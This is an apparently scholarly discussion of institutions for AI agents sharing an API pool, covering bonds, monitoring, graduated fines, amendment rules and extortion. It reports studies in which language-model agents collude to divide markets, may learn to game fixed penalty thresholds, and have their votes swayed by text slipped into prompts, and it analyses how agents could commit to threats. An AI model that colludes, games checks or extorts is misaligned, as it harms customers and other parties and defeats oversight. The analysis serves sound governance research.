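*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses bonds to compensate people for damage an agent causes while acting within its permissions, such as deleting too many rows from a database. Before the agent acts, a contract fixes what it may touch, how to restore the data, which losses count, and a formula and upper limit for the payout. If the agent causes damage, the system tries to restore the data, and the bond then pays for the remaining loss up to the limit.

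In simulated database failures, the scheme roughly halved the uncompensated harm compared with permission checks and recovery alone. An ordinary escrow account with the same payout rule did exactly as well, so the blockchain version changed only whom the parties had to trust.

Uncompensated harm fell from 6,260 units with a bond of half the maximum payout to 4,760 units with a bond equal to the maximum payout. Larger bonds did not reduce it further because the payout limit had become the constraint. As the bond grew, the share of it in use fell from 67% to 3%. A large bond was useful only when many claims arrived together. A bond of ten times the maximum payout covered bursts of eight claims but not bursts of sixteen.

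### Who monitors and who punishes

The provider is the obvious monitor for the pool, but the firms could also watch and punish one another. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner argue that self-governance is possible, disputing the common assumption that people facing strong temptation can't make credible commitments unless an outside authority enforces them. Their conference version of the same name points to fishers, irrigators and herders who organise themselves, monitor one another and punish those who break their commitments. They then ran laboratory experiments in which some groups could only talk, some could only fine one another, and some could do both.

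Whether AI agents can govern themselves in this way is much less clear. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) simulated agents that harvest a renewable stock. In the version with simple rule-following agents, each agent could inspect a randomly chosen peer in each round and give up some of its own payoff to punish it. Cooperation faded when the researchers switched punishment off. They also ran the simulation with language models, which differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation.

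Random inspection would work moderately well in the pool. If each firm inspects one of the other three at random each day, a firm that overdraws escapes detection with probability (2/3)³, or about 0.30. The probability of detection, *p*, is then about 0.70, and a charge of 6 is just enough if the inspectors never accuse anyone wrongly. If each firm inspects only every other day on average, *p* falls to about 0.42 and the charge has to exceed 9.5.

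Punishing is harder to share. Suppose a firm must give up 1 to take 3 from an overdrawer, a common ratio in experiments. To take 6, the punisher gives up 2. If this prevents an overdraft the next day, the punisher gets its 2 back, but the other two compliant firms also gain 2 each without giving up anything. Each firm would therefore rather leave the punishing to another. Economists call this a second-order dilemma because enforcing cooperation is itself a cooperation problem.

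*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would spend tokens to reward or punish one another. In its simulation, SanctSim, seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that didn't, then chose how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's project. The simulation multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the group's members. Members of the sanctioning group could then spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent gave the recipient one token as a reward or took away three as a punishment. The researchers compared the models with people who had played a similar game in a 2006 experiment.

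| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share choosing the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | 92.9%, at the end | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100.0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
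| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |

People punished more often than they rewarded, and every model did the opposite. The models trained to reason at length (o1-mini and o3-mini in the table) contributed less than the others, and o1-mini mostly avoided the sanctioning group. Relative to how often they rewarded, though, they punished more than most of the other models did.

Punishment may even have hurt them. Each player would get 40 if nobody contributed or sanctioned anyone, and only punishment can push the average below that. With high reasoning, o3-mini averaged 37.0, so the group lost more through punishment than it gained from cooperating, just as burned fines can exceed the value of an agreement. But that figure comes from a single run, and all these models are now old. The agents also received new identifiers every round, so none could single out a repeat offender.

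Other evidence suggests that language models punish the wrong agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that in a public goods game, models tended to punish those who had contributed more. They weren't retaliating, since the punishment an agent received in one round had almost no correlation with the punishment it gave in the next. Adding the punishment stage reduced cooperation, and changing the prompt's term for the sanction between "punishment", "fee" and "deduction" made no difference.

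When agents write the rules, they seem to prefer that someone else impose the penalties. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents deliberated about rules for three simulated environments, ten times in each. They often proposed penalties, but always ones for the simulation software or an overseer to impose. They did not propose that agents pay to punish one another in any of the 30 runs. This preference makes sense for the four firms, because if a provider collects charges automatically, no firm has to pay for enforcement and no agent chooses whom to punish.

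### A published rule set with automatic penalties

The clearest test of automatic penalties on language-model agents deals with a different kind of problem, collusion between companies. In *Institutional AI* (January 2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tried to stop two simulated companies from colluding. Each company was run by a language model, and both sold the same two products over many rounds. In each round, a company chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The companies could make more money by dividing the market so that each dominated a different product. An earlier study had found that language models do this without being told to collude and without talking to each other.

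The researchers compared three sets of conditions:

- *No rules.* The companies simply pursued profit.
- *A written prohibition.* Each company's prompt included a fixed text that forbade collusion and market division.
- *An institution.* A published rule set, which the researchers call a governance graph, listed the possible standings of a company, the evidence that would move it from one to another, and the consequences.

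Under the institution, a company started in good standing. If it broke the rules, it could receive a warning, then fines, and finally a suspension from the market. A monitoring program compared public market data with fixed thresholds to find companies that changed output together, stopped varying their output relative to each other, dominated a product or specialised too heavily. The program used no language model, so companies couldn't change its findings by arguing with it. Another program imposed the warnings, fines and suspensions. It could take only the steps in the published rules, and it recorded each one in an append-only log.

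Fines rose from 35% of a company's profit for the round to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended company produced nothing for several rounds. Warnings and suspensions expired. A company also earned a credit for two consecutive rounds in which the market had recovered, which it could use to reduce its fine by one level. In every round, both companies received a notice about their standing, the penalties they faced and how to recover.

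Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash against copies of themselves and against one another, in 90 runs per set of conditions. They rated collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe) by how far specialisation and concentration exceeded what independent competitors would produce.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
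| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The institution reduced collusion in all six pairings of models, but the prohibition did not reliably reduce it. Under the prohibition, the average collusion rating fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with two Grok companies but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with two GPT-5 Mini companies. Telling each agent in its prompt to respect its quota may therefore do little to protect a shared pool.

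The researchers say that to deter collusion, the expected penalty (the chance of detection times the loss that follows) must be at least as large as the extra profit from colluding. This is the firms' formula without the term for mistaken charges. The researchers accounted for errors when they set the thresholds, accepting that the program would miss some early collusion so that it would rarely accuse companies that were competing.

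The threat of penalties often failed to deter the agents. The institution acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The agents seem to have learned from penalties, or tolerated them, more than they anticipated them. The experiment also can't show how much of the improvement came from the fines, because the institution gave the companies new feedback every round, while the written prohibition never changed.

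Another weakness is that the researchers measured success partly with the same quantities that triggered the fines. A company that learned to stay just under the thresholds would look less collusive even if its customers were no better off. Profits fell by 16%, which suggests some real change, but part of that fall was the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

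Several differences limit what the result implies for a shared resource. In the market, the companies gained by cooperating at their customers' expense, and the institution fined them without their consent to break up that cooperation. In the pool, the fines would support an agreement the firms had chosen, so the firms should accept them more readily. But the monitoring program had access to everything the two companies produced, while the provider has to work out which of four firms is behind a hidden account. The companies also couldn't avoid a fine by refusing to pay, leaving the market or coming back under another name. If firms in the pool could, even a fine of 100% of profit might not deter them.

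### Disputes and unreliable monitors

At an error rate of 0.05, a compliant firm can expect between four and five mistaken charges during the three-month agreement, so the firms need a way to contest them. A good appeal process can remove most of these charges with little loss of deterrence. Suppose an appeal clears 80% of the compliant firms that the provider charges, but also 10% of the overdrawers. The chance that a compliant firm is penalised falls from 0.05 to 0.01, while the chance that an overdrawer is penalised falls from 0.80 to 0.72. The charge now has to exceed 5.63 instead of 5.33 to deter overdrafts, so 6 is still enough.

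Evidence that is easy to check should settle most cases before they reach an arbitrator. Bindschaedler and colleagues grade evidence by who can vouch for it. If anyone can check a record from public data, or if the service provider has signed it, a claim succeeds automatically unless someone challenges it within a set period. A record that only the agent's own operator has signed goes to an arbitrator. A party's unsupported account carries the least weight, and if there is no other evidence, the contract's default rule applies. For the pool, the provider's signed count of calls on the joint account could trigger a charge automatically. An accusation about a second account usually rests on inference from billing details and traffic, so it should go to the arbitrator whenever the accused firm objects.

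Automatic settlement is safe only if somebody is willing to challenge false claims. Suppose the claimant and the challenger each deposit *b*, the loser forfeits its deposit to the winner, and checking the claim costs *c*. A challenge then pays on average only if the chance that the claim is false exceeds

(1 + *c*/*b*)/2

With deposits of 6 and a checking cost of 1, a challenger can expect to profit only if it is more than about 58% sure that the claim is false. The threshold rises to 75% with deposits of 2, and with deposits of 1 a challenge is never profitable. Small claims may therefore go unchecked. In deliberately severe simulations by Bindschaedler and colleagues, uncompensated losses rose to about five times their usual level when nobody challenged inflated claims, and the system rejected 58% of valid claims when challengers colluded. The four firms have more reason to check than strangers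 would, because each has money at stake in every report.

Arbitration can also cost more than the sum in dispute. At one set of assumed blockchain prices, Bindschaedler and colleagues put the transaction fees for a contested claim at $309, nearly a third of the $1,000 maximum payout, before any arbitrator's fee. A firm won't spend 10 to recover a charge of 6 unless the loser has to reimburse the winner. The arbitration rules that Bindschaedler and colleagues adopt require this reimbursement, which also discourages hopeless appeals.

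Graduated penalties limit the damage from mistakes, and Ostrom's principles for shared resources include them. But the governance graph's penalty scale would need changes before the firms could use it. It starts with a warning that carries no penalty, so an agent could gain 4 by overdrawing once, comply until the warning expired and then overdraw again. A penalty of 6 for the first overdraft, with larger penalties for repeated ones, would work better.

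The firms also have to choose the period over which they count repeat charges. If they suspended any firm with three charges in total, and the provider's errors were independent from day to day, a compliant firm would have about an 84% chance of reaching three within the three months. A rule of three charges in one week works far better. In any given week, a compliant firm would have about a 0.4% chance of being suspended, and a firm that overdrew every day would have a more than 99% chance. The errors may not be independent, though. If the provider confuses Firm B with the same outsider every day, Firm B will be suspended within the week unless it can appeal.

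A corrupt monitor is a worse problem than a careless one. Firm A gains 4 from an unreported overdraft, so it would pay the provider up to 4 not to report it, even though the other firms lose 6. The firms can require the provider to post a bond too. If an outside auditor checks one day in ten and always finds any report suppressed that day, the bond has to exceed 40, because a one-in-ten chance of losing it must outweigh a bribe of 4. More frequent audits would allow a smaller bond. The auditor would need the provider's raw logs, and the firms should choose the auditor themselves, since one that depends on the provider for its fees could also be bribed.

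## Deciding who may change the rules

The easier an agreement is to change, the less it binds the firms. A charge of 6, for example, protects nobody if three of the firms can vote to abolish it. But forbidding all changes could leave the firms stuck with quotas that no longer suit them. They need an *institution*, a standing set of rules and roles that determines who may make decisions, monitor compliance, punish violations and change the rules.

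### Why a group would limit its own later choices

In *institutional pre-commitment*, a group limits what it, or its rulers, may decide later. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave economists' best-known reason for doing so in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government doesn't want houses on a flood plain and announces that it will never build dams there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But once houses are there, the government's best choice is to protect them. People foresee this, so they build on the plain, and the government ends up paying for the dams.

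The government's preferences, unlike those of Strotz's consumer, stay the same. Its plan was good because of how it would influence builders, and that reason disappears once they have built. Kydland and Prescott therefore preferred fixed rules to case-by-case decisions, and wanted changes to the rules to be slow and difficult except in emergencies. For example, they suggested that new rules take effect only after two years.

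Such limits can benefit even a ruler. *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, describes how England's Stuart kings forced subjects to lend them money and then delayed repayment, which made people reluctant to lend. After the Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to tax and could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to about £17 million in 1697, because lenders had better reason to expect repayment. War also increased the need for loans, and economic historians still dispute how much the new limits contributed.

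In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster described constitutions as a form of self-binding, like Ulysses having his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. He partly withdrew the comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), because the people who write constitutions often want to bind others, such as future majorities.

Kydland and Prescott's problem applies directly to the pool. Before 1 March, the other three firms need Firm D's signature, so they promise it 1,000 calls a day. By April, Firm D has posted its bond and built its work around that quota, and the three would gain by cutting it. If Firm D expects this, it won't sign, and all four firms will get 8 instead of 10. The three are therefore better off if they can't cut the quota.

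In North and Weingast's account, the remedy was to give people who stood to lose a say in the decision. English lenders could also rely on a Parliament that had just replaced a king. The firms have no such backing, but their registry can reject any amendment that lacks the required signatures, as long as its operator can't override the rejection.

Elster's doubt applies mainly to latecomers. The four founders bind themselves and one another, while a fifth firm that joins in April has to accept rules it never voted on. It can decline to join, but a firm that depends on the provider as its only supplier may not have that choice.

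### Institutions for software agents

Early research on multi-agent systems left rule changes to the designer. In the 1990s, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied *social laws*, which a designer fixes before the agents start. A law might require robots to keep to the right, which prevents collisions but lets every robot reach its destination. This approach suits a designer who controls all the robots and can foresee what they will need.

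An *electronic institution* sets roles and procedures for agents with different owners. Marc Esteva and colleagues developed ISLANDER, a language for specifying such institutions, and AMELI, software for running them. Agents could then interact under common rules without trusting one another's code, but someone still had to decide when those rules should change.

Elinor Ostrom's case for self-governance also covers who may change the rules. She studied communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and elsewhere that had managed shared resources for long periods, and identified eight principles that long-lived institutions tended to share. In her 2009 Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, she points out that large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world challenge the presumption that governments always do better than users.

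| Ostrom's principle | Equivalent in the API pool |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries for the resource and its users | A list of the logins that may draw on the account |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Quotas that fall when the pool shrinks |
| Users take part in changing the rules | Votes for all four firms |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | An auditor chosen by the firms |
| Graduated sanctions | Larger charges for repeated overdrafts |
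| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | An arbitrator |
| No challenge from outside authorities to the users' right to organise | A provider that respects the agreed quotas |
| Larger systems built from smaller ones | Each firm divides its quota among its own agents |

In *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, the principle on changing the rules requires the group that can modify them to include most of the people they affect. It doesn't specify how many of the group's members must agree to a change.

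Ostrom also distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules govern daily use, for example by setting a quota of 1,000 calls. Collective-choice rules determine how the group sets operational rules, for instance by a vote of three firms out of four. Constitutional rules determine who may set the collective-choice rules, and how. Higher-level rules are harder to change, so users have a stable procedure even while they argue about quotas.

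Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012), in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, turned six of the eight principles into formal rules for software agents. They used the Event Calculus, a logic for working out what is true at each moment from the events so far. An agent *A* has the power to vote on a motion under this rule:

*A* can cast a valid vote ← the ballot is open, *A* is a member, and *A* has not yet voted

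Anyone can send a message that looks like a vote, but it counts only if all three conditions hold. When the ballot closes, the agent in charge (the "head") must declare the result that follows from the votes, and that declaration changes the operational rule.

Pitt and colleagues also separate power from permission. In one version of their rules, an official has the power to expel any member but permission to expel only those with enough past sanctions. An expulsion that breaks the rules therefore still takes effect. The firms should avoid this mismatch between power and permission for quotas. If three firms had the power to cut Firm D's quota without permission, Firm D would lose its calls first and have to complain afterwards.

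### Testing Ostrom's principles in software

In the simulations, 100 members and 20 outsiders drew on a pool that held up to 10,000 units. The supply varied, and a run lasted up to 500 steps. At each step, either requests were met in full, in order of arrival, until the pool ran out, or the members received equal rations. Pitt and colleagues added the principles one at a time and ran each combination 100 times. The percentages below, calculated from their totals, show what the agents obtained as a share of the theoretical maximum.

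| Members' behaviour | Principles in force | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| All comply | Boundaries only | 30% |
| All comply | + rules that fit conditions | 39% |
| All comply | + members vote on the rules | almost 100% |
| Half may take too much, and some make mistakes | The same three principles | 38% |
| Half may take too much, and some make mistakes | + monitoring | 50% |
| Half may take too much, and some make mistakes | + graduated sanctions | 77% |
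| Half may take too much, and some make mistakes | + appeals | 79% |

When compliant members voted on the allocation method, every pool lasted to the end. Without the vote, most ran dry after about 140 steps. Self-government may not explain the difference, because the members voted at every step, while the outside manager they replaced had reconsidered the method only every 50 steps. Both used much the same test, choosing rationing unless the pool was fairly full, so a manager that decided as often as the members might have done equally well. No group of members tried to vote itself a larger share, so the result also doesn't show whether the pools would last if one did.

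With less compliant members, monitoring saved most of the pools but led to the expulsion of well over half the members, often for honest mistakes. Graduated sanctions gave agents a chance to improve, so many more stayed.

Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for a lasting institution. "Necessary" seems too strong, because frequent monitoring ruined groups that didn't need it. Each check used 50 units, and when all the members complied, frequent checks cut the share of the maximum from 99% to 20%. When half the members could take too much, the same checks raised it from 30% to 65%. A group therefore needs to be able to change its rules when its membership changes. The simulations didn't account for the resources such a change would take, and they had no constitutional rules.

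### Agents that write their own laws

The members in those simulations chose between rules that the researchers had written. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let language-model agents write the rules themselves. Five agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needed 7 fish a round to survive. The fish left after each round's catch doubled, up to the lake's capacity. A round had five steps:

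1. The agents decide how much to catch.
2. They discuss the results, and may propose laws as short Python programs. A law can limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or remove a member.
3. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the game. If it finds an error, the author gets up to two chances to fix it.
4. The agents read a one-sentence summary and a list of immediate effects, then vote. A majority enacts the law.
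5. The law runs automatically in every later round until the agents amend or repeal it.

Rehm tested eight models, running each five times in every condition, and used groups that could talk but not make laws as a comparison. A run counted as a success if the group lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved. A group that deliberately removed a member could still succeed, so success doesn't always mean that the whole group survived.

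| Condition | Sustainable catch per round (35 needed) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Under abundance, the success rate rose by 22.5 percentage points. The evidence for this is weak, because the gain is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made (*p* = 0.21). The gain also depended heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes to four out of five, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three successes to one. The advantage had already disappeared under duress, when careful saving in the early rounds could still have fed all five agents.

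Under fatal scarcity, the lake could feed four agents but not five. The agents proposed 118 laws whose previews named someone for removal, and passed two of them. Of the 118, 91 would have removed at least two agents at once.

Rehm tested what put voters off by varying when one removal law would take effect and what the ballot showed. Voters approved the law 8.3% of the time when it removed a named agent at once, and 54.7% when it would remove an unnamed agent later. When the ballot named the agent that the delayed law would remove, approval fell to 32.6%. Two-thirds of the voters shown the usual summary of the delayed law mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most of them hadn't overlooked it.

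The four firms could make a similar mistake with an amendment that cuts the quota of "the heaviest user" once demand passes some level. A preview based on today's demand would show no effect. The registry should test each amendment under several conditions, including a much smaller pool, and list what every firm would lose.

Rehm also tried three changes under fatal scarcity. Starting the group with 100 units of savings raised the success rate to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Letting the models reason at length also raised it to 27.5%, but every successful group removed members. When one agent could enact laws alone, the rate was 15.0%, not significantly higher than under majority voting. A reserve set aside in good times may therefore be easier to agree on than cuts during a shortage. Rehm did not test other voting thresholds or let the agents change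 the voting procedure itself.

### Three firms against the fourth

Suppose the four firms allow any three of them to amend the agreement. Firms A, B and C vote to cut Firm D's quota from 1,000 calls to 400 and take 200 extra calls each. The provider blocks calls above the new quotas, so Firm D can't overdraw and pay the charge instead. If the extra calls are worth 2 to each of the three, and Firm D loses 8 because it can't finish its main job, the payoffs are:

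| | Firms A, B and C | Firm D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original quotas | 10 each | 10 | 40 |
| After the vote | 12 each | 2 | 38 |

Nobody has broken the agreement, yet Firm D would have done better without one, since it would then have got 8.

The winners aren't secure either. Firm D can propose to cut Firm A's quota from 1,200 to 600 and share the 600 calls among Firms B, C and D. All three would gain, so the proposal would pass. Under majority amendment, any three firms can always vote to take the fourth's calls, so no quota is ever settled.

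Unanimity prevents this, because Firm D would vote against the cut. The registry entry already requires all four signatures for an amendment.

### A pool that halves overnight

Suppose the provider reduces the pool from 4,000 calls a day to 2,000. The quotas still add up to 4,000, so if every firm works at its usual pace, the pool is used up around midday. Suppose the unfinished work leaves each firm with a payoff of 3. Quotas of 500 would let each firm complete half its work and get a payoff of 5.

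All four firms prefer quotas of 500 to the old ones, but under unanimity any one of them can block the change. Firm A might refuse to sign unless it gets 680 calls and the others get 440 each. At 0.01 per call, the others would each get 4.4, which is still more than the 3 they get under the old quotas, so they might give in. If two firms make such demands, negotiations may stall, and every day of delay costs the group 8.

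If a majority could amend the rules, the firms could repair them quickly, but three firms could also vote to take 600 calls each and leave the fourth with 200. They could plausibly justify this by pointing to the shortage.

The firms can avoid the problem by writing each quota as a quarter of the day's pool instead of 1,000 calls. A smaller pool then lowers every quota without a vote. This follows Ostrom's principle that rules should fit local conditions. However, a formula covers only changes the firms foresaw. It wouldn't help if the meter failed or the provider began charging different prices at different hours.

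### Remedies for both problems

| Rule | If three firms target the fourth | If the pool halves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three votes for any change | Allows it | Permits a quick repair, on terms that three firms choose | No quota is settled |
| Four votes for any change | Blocks it | Lets one firm hold out | Bad rules are hard to remove |
| Four votes for quotas, three for routine matters | Blocks open cuts | Doesn't help with quotas | A routine change may amount to a cut |
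| Expiry date | Limits how long a cut lasts | Limits how long an unworkable quota lasts | Each renewal reopens the bargaining |
| Emergency clause for equal, temporary cuts | Prevents a cut aimed at one firm | Permits a quick repair | Light users lose little by voting for a cut |
| Exit with return of the bond | Limits how much the three can take | Doesn't repair the pool | One departure can end the agreement |

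*Different thresholds.* The firms could let any three of them move the deadline for usage reports, but require all four to agree to changes in shares, charges or bonds. Changing the thresholds should also require all four, or three firms could lower the threshold for shares and then cut Firm D's quota. Three firms could also start counting Firm D's failed calls as use and call this a routine change to the meter. A safer rule would require the consent of any firm that an amendment would leave worse off than the others, whatever the amendment is called.

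Ruan and Zhang combine different thresholds with different decision-makers. In their design, agents set budgets and deadlines, but only humans can change the foundational contracts, which hold the hard constraints and the limits on each role. Rehm notes that they report no completed evaluation, but Rehm's own results support keeping humans in charge of important changes. Under fatal scarcity, agents voted for their own removal 34% of the time. A short note in the prompt praising sacrifice for the group raised this to 91%, and one urging self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. Anyone who can slip text into an agent's prompt may therefore be able to change its vote, so an officer of each firm should sign any change to the shares.

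*Expiry dates.* The whole agreement expires on 31 May, so a bad rule can last three months at most. The firms could instead make each amendment expire after two weeks unless all four renew it. If the pool is still half its old size when an amendment expires and the quotas return to 1,000 calls, the midday stoppages will return too. The firms can avoid this by making quarter shares the fallback.

*Emergency clauses.* Three of the four firms could be allowed to cut all quotas by the same percentage for up to seven days, with any extension requiring all four to agree. The provider's signed notice of reduced capacity should trigger the clause, because a majority that could declare an emergency itself would be tempted to do so when capacity hadn't fallen. The same percentage cut can also affect firms unequally. A firm that normally makes only 500 calls a day loses nothing when its quota falls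 from 1,000 to 500, so it may vote for a cut that the pool doesn't need.

The agreement lets Firm D leave with seven days' notice, which ends it for everyone. If the other three firms cut Firm D's quota with immediate effect, each of them gains 2 a day for seven days, a total of 14. After that, each gets 8 a day instead of 10, so they come out ahead only if fewer than 14 days remain when they make the cut. The firms can prevent this by delaying quota changes for ten days, so that Firm D can leave before a cut takes effect. This is a shorter version of Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay. Emergency cuts would need an exception.

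Even the right to leave immediately doesn't protect everything Firm D gains from the agreement. A cut of 1.5 a day would still leave it with 8.5, more than the 8 it would get by leaving. The bond can also discourage a firm from leaving. Suppose a cut leaves Firm D with 7, so it would gain 1 a day by leaving. If the other firms could keep its bond of 12, it would benefit from leaving only if more than 12 days remained. The provider should therefore return the bond without a vote as soon as Firm D has paid any charges it owes.

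## Ruling out agreements that harm others

The bonds, signatures and automatic payments that hold the four firms to their quotas could also commit one of them to carrying out a threat, or all four to a cartel. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, therefore calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use".

### Extortion

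Suppose all four firms are keeping to their quotas. Firm D's agent announces that it will flood the pool with useless calls unless each of the others pays it 3. Flooding would cost Firm D 1 and each other firm 5.

| | Firm D | Each other firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The others pay | 19 | 7 | 40 |
| They refuse and Firm D backs down | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| They refuse and Firm D floods the pool | 9 | 5 | 24 |

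If Firm D can't bind itself, the others can ignore its threat, because once they have refused, flooding would only lower Firm D's payoff from 10 to 9.

Now suppose Firm D first puts 2 into a smart contract, which returns the money only if the others pay or the meter shows a flood. If the others refuse, backing down would leave Firm D with 8, so it would rather flood and get 9. The others would then get 7 by paying and 5 by refusing, so they do better to pay. Any deposit above 1 is enough, and Firm D never expects to lose it.

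One refusal triggers the flood, so a firm that pays while another refuses could end with 2. Firm D can remove that worry by refunding everyone unless all three pay, much as the firms' own agreement took effect only with four signatures. Firm D gains 9 if the firms pay and loses 1 if they don't, so the threat is worth making if the chance of payment is above 10%. Hammond and colleagues add that ransomware works better if the attacker can commit to restoring the victim's data. Firm D could similarly bind itself not to make a new demand the next day.

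The registry could refuse to record threats. *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä's analysis for the Center on Long-Term Risk, suggests building a rule against extortion into any shared system for verifying commitments. Human law already has such a rule. For example, a kidnapper can't hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostages.

Threats are hard to define. Like a threat, the charge of 6 makes a firm worse off if it does something the others dislike, but that firm has signed the contract. A registry could refuse any commitment to harm someone who hasn't signed, if the harm depends on what that person does and the committing agent would otherwise have no interest in causing it. Firm D might then describe its flood as a genuine job that it will postpone for a fee. This is ordinary trade if the job is worth something to Firm D, but the registry may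 not be able to tell whether it is. The rule would also block some useful deterrents, such as a commitment to retaliate against an outsider who floods the pool.

Firm D can also avoid the registry by using a public blockchain. In the pool, the provider's hard limit is a better defence, because it stops Firm D's agent from flooding the joint account, whatever agreements the agent has signed. But the limit doesn't cover undisclosed accounts.

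The other three firms could instead bind themselves in advance not to pay. If each posts a bond of 3 that it loses by paying, it ends up with 4 if it pays and 5 if it refuses. Firm D can then expect only 9 from making the threat, so it doesn't threaten them. All three firms have to bind themselves, because if only Firms A and B do, Firm D can demand almost 5 from Firm C alone.

This defence works against threats made through any device, but only if Firm D learns of it before binding itself. If it learns too late, the flood goes ahead and the total falls to 24. A firm might also treat a fair claim for compensation as extortion, so the bond should exempt any payment that the arbitrator orders. The registry's refusal carries less risk and should come first, with the bonds protecting against threats made elsewhere.

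*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to make failed threats less harmful. A firm gives its agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra aim that the firm doesn't care about. For example, Firm A's agent might mind Firm D burning 1 unit of its own money as much as it minds a flood. Firm D can then threaten to burn the money instead of threatening a flood, at the same cost to itself and with the same chance of being paid. Firm D may still extort money, but if the others refuse, they keep their 10 and Firm D ends with 9.

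It is hard to make a model respond equally to surrogate and ordinary threats, because it may give in less readily when it knows that the threatened act is harmless. One method therefore used three separate prompts to check for a surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary one, and decide how to respond to the rewritten version alone. Across 101 scenarios, this method and fine-tuning (further training on examples) did about equally well, and both did much better than a simple instruction. The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and the agents could only give in or refuse. Firm D would also need good reason to believe that the others' agents had the surrogate goal.

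### Races to commit

A threat and a bond against paying each work if made before the other. Each side therefore has a reason to bind itself early, perhaps before it has thought things through. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible demand because giving in is by then its better option. It also makes demands whenever it expects others to give in. The advantage goes to the agent whose commitment the other learns about before committing itself, which needn't be the agent that acted first.

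Suppose the provider offers Firms A and B 1,000 extra calls a day, worth 10 in total, once they agree how to divide them. At the start, each firm chooses either to negotiate or to bind itself to accept no fewer than 700 calls, without seeing the other's choice. Each cell gives Firm A's payoff from the extra calls, then Firm B's.

| | Firm B negotiates | Firm B binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A negotiates | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
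| Firm A binds itself | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

If Firm B binds itself with probability *x*, Firm A expects 5 − 2*x* from negotiating and 7 − 7*x* from binding itself, so binding is better if *x* is below 0.4. In one equilibrium, each firm binds itself with probability 0.4. The demands then clash 16% of the time, and each firm averages 4.2 instead of 5. If the firms can demand 900 calls instead of 700, the demands clash 64% of the time and the average falls to 1.8.

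Agents can end up in this position without being greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These standard formulas for dividing gains can give different answers. When the systems meet years later, each treats the other's demand as bullying and neither can back down. Firms that bind themselves never to pay extortion run a similar risk if they define extortion differently.

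One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes them to commit before they have worked out what a better commitment would be. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. But people fight more when no authority governs them, and an AI system might bind itself just by changing its code. Others might also find its threats easier to believe and harder to punish. A third objection is that any system foolish enough to join such a race would be too foolish to do much damage. Kokotajlo says only that he hopes this is true.

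A more technical objection is that an agent can remove the incentive to move first. Firm B could adopt a policy of accepting a demand for 700 calls with a probability just under 5/7. Firm A would then expect slightly less than 5 from the demand, so it would do better to negotiate. If it made the demand anyway, the calls would be wasted less than a third of the time. This seems a good policy, but Firm A has to know about it before binding itself. If Firm A binds itself expecting Firm B to give in, the policy only limits the damage.

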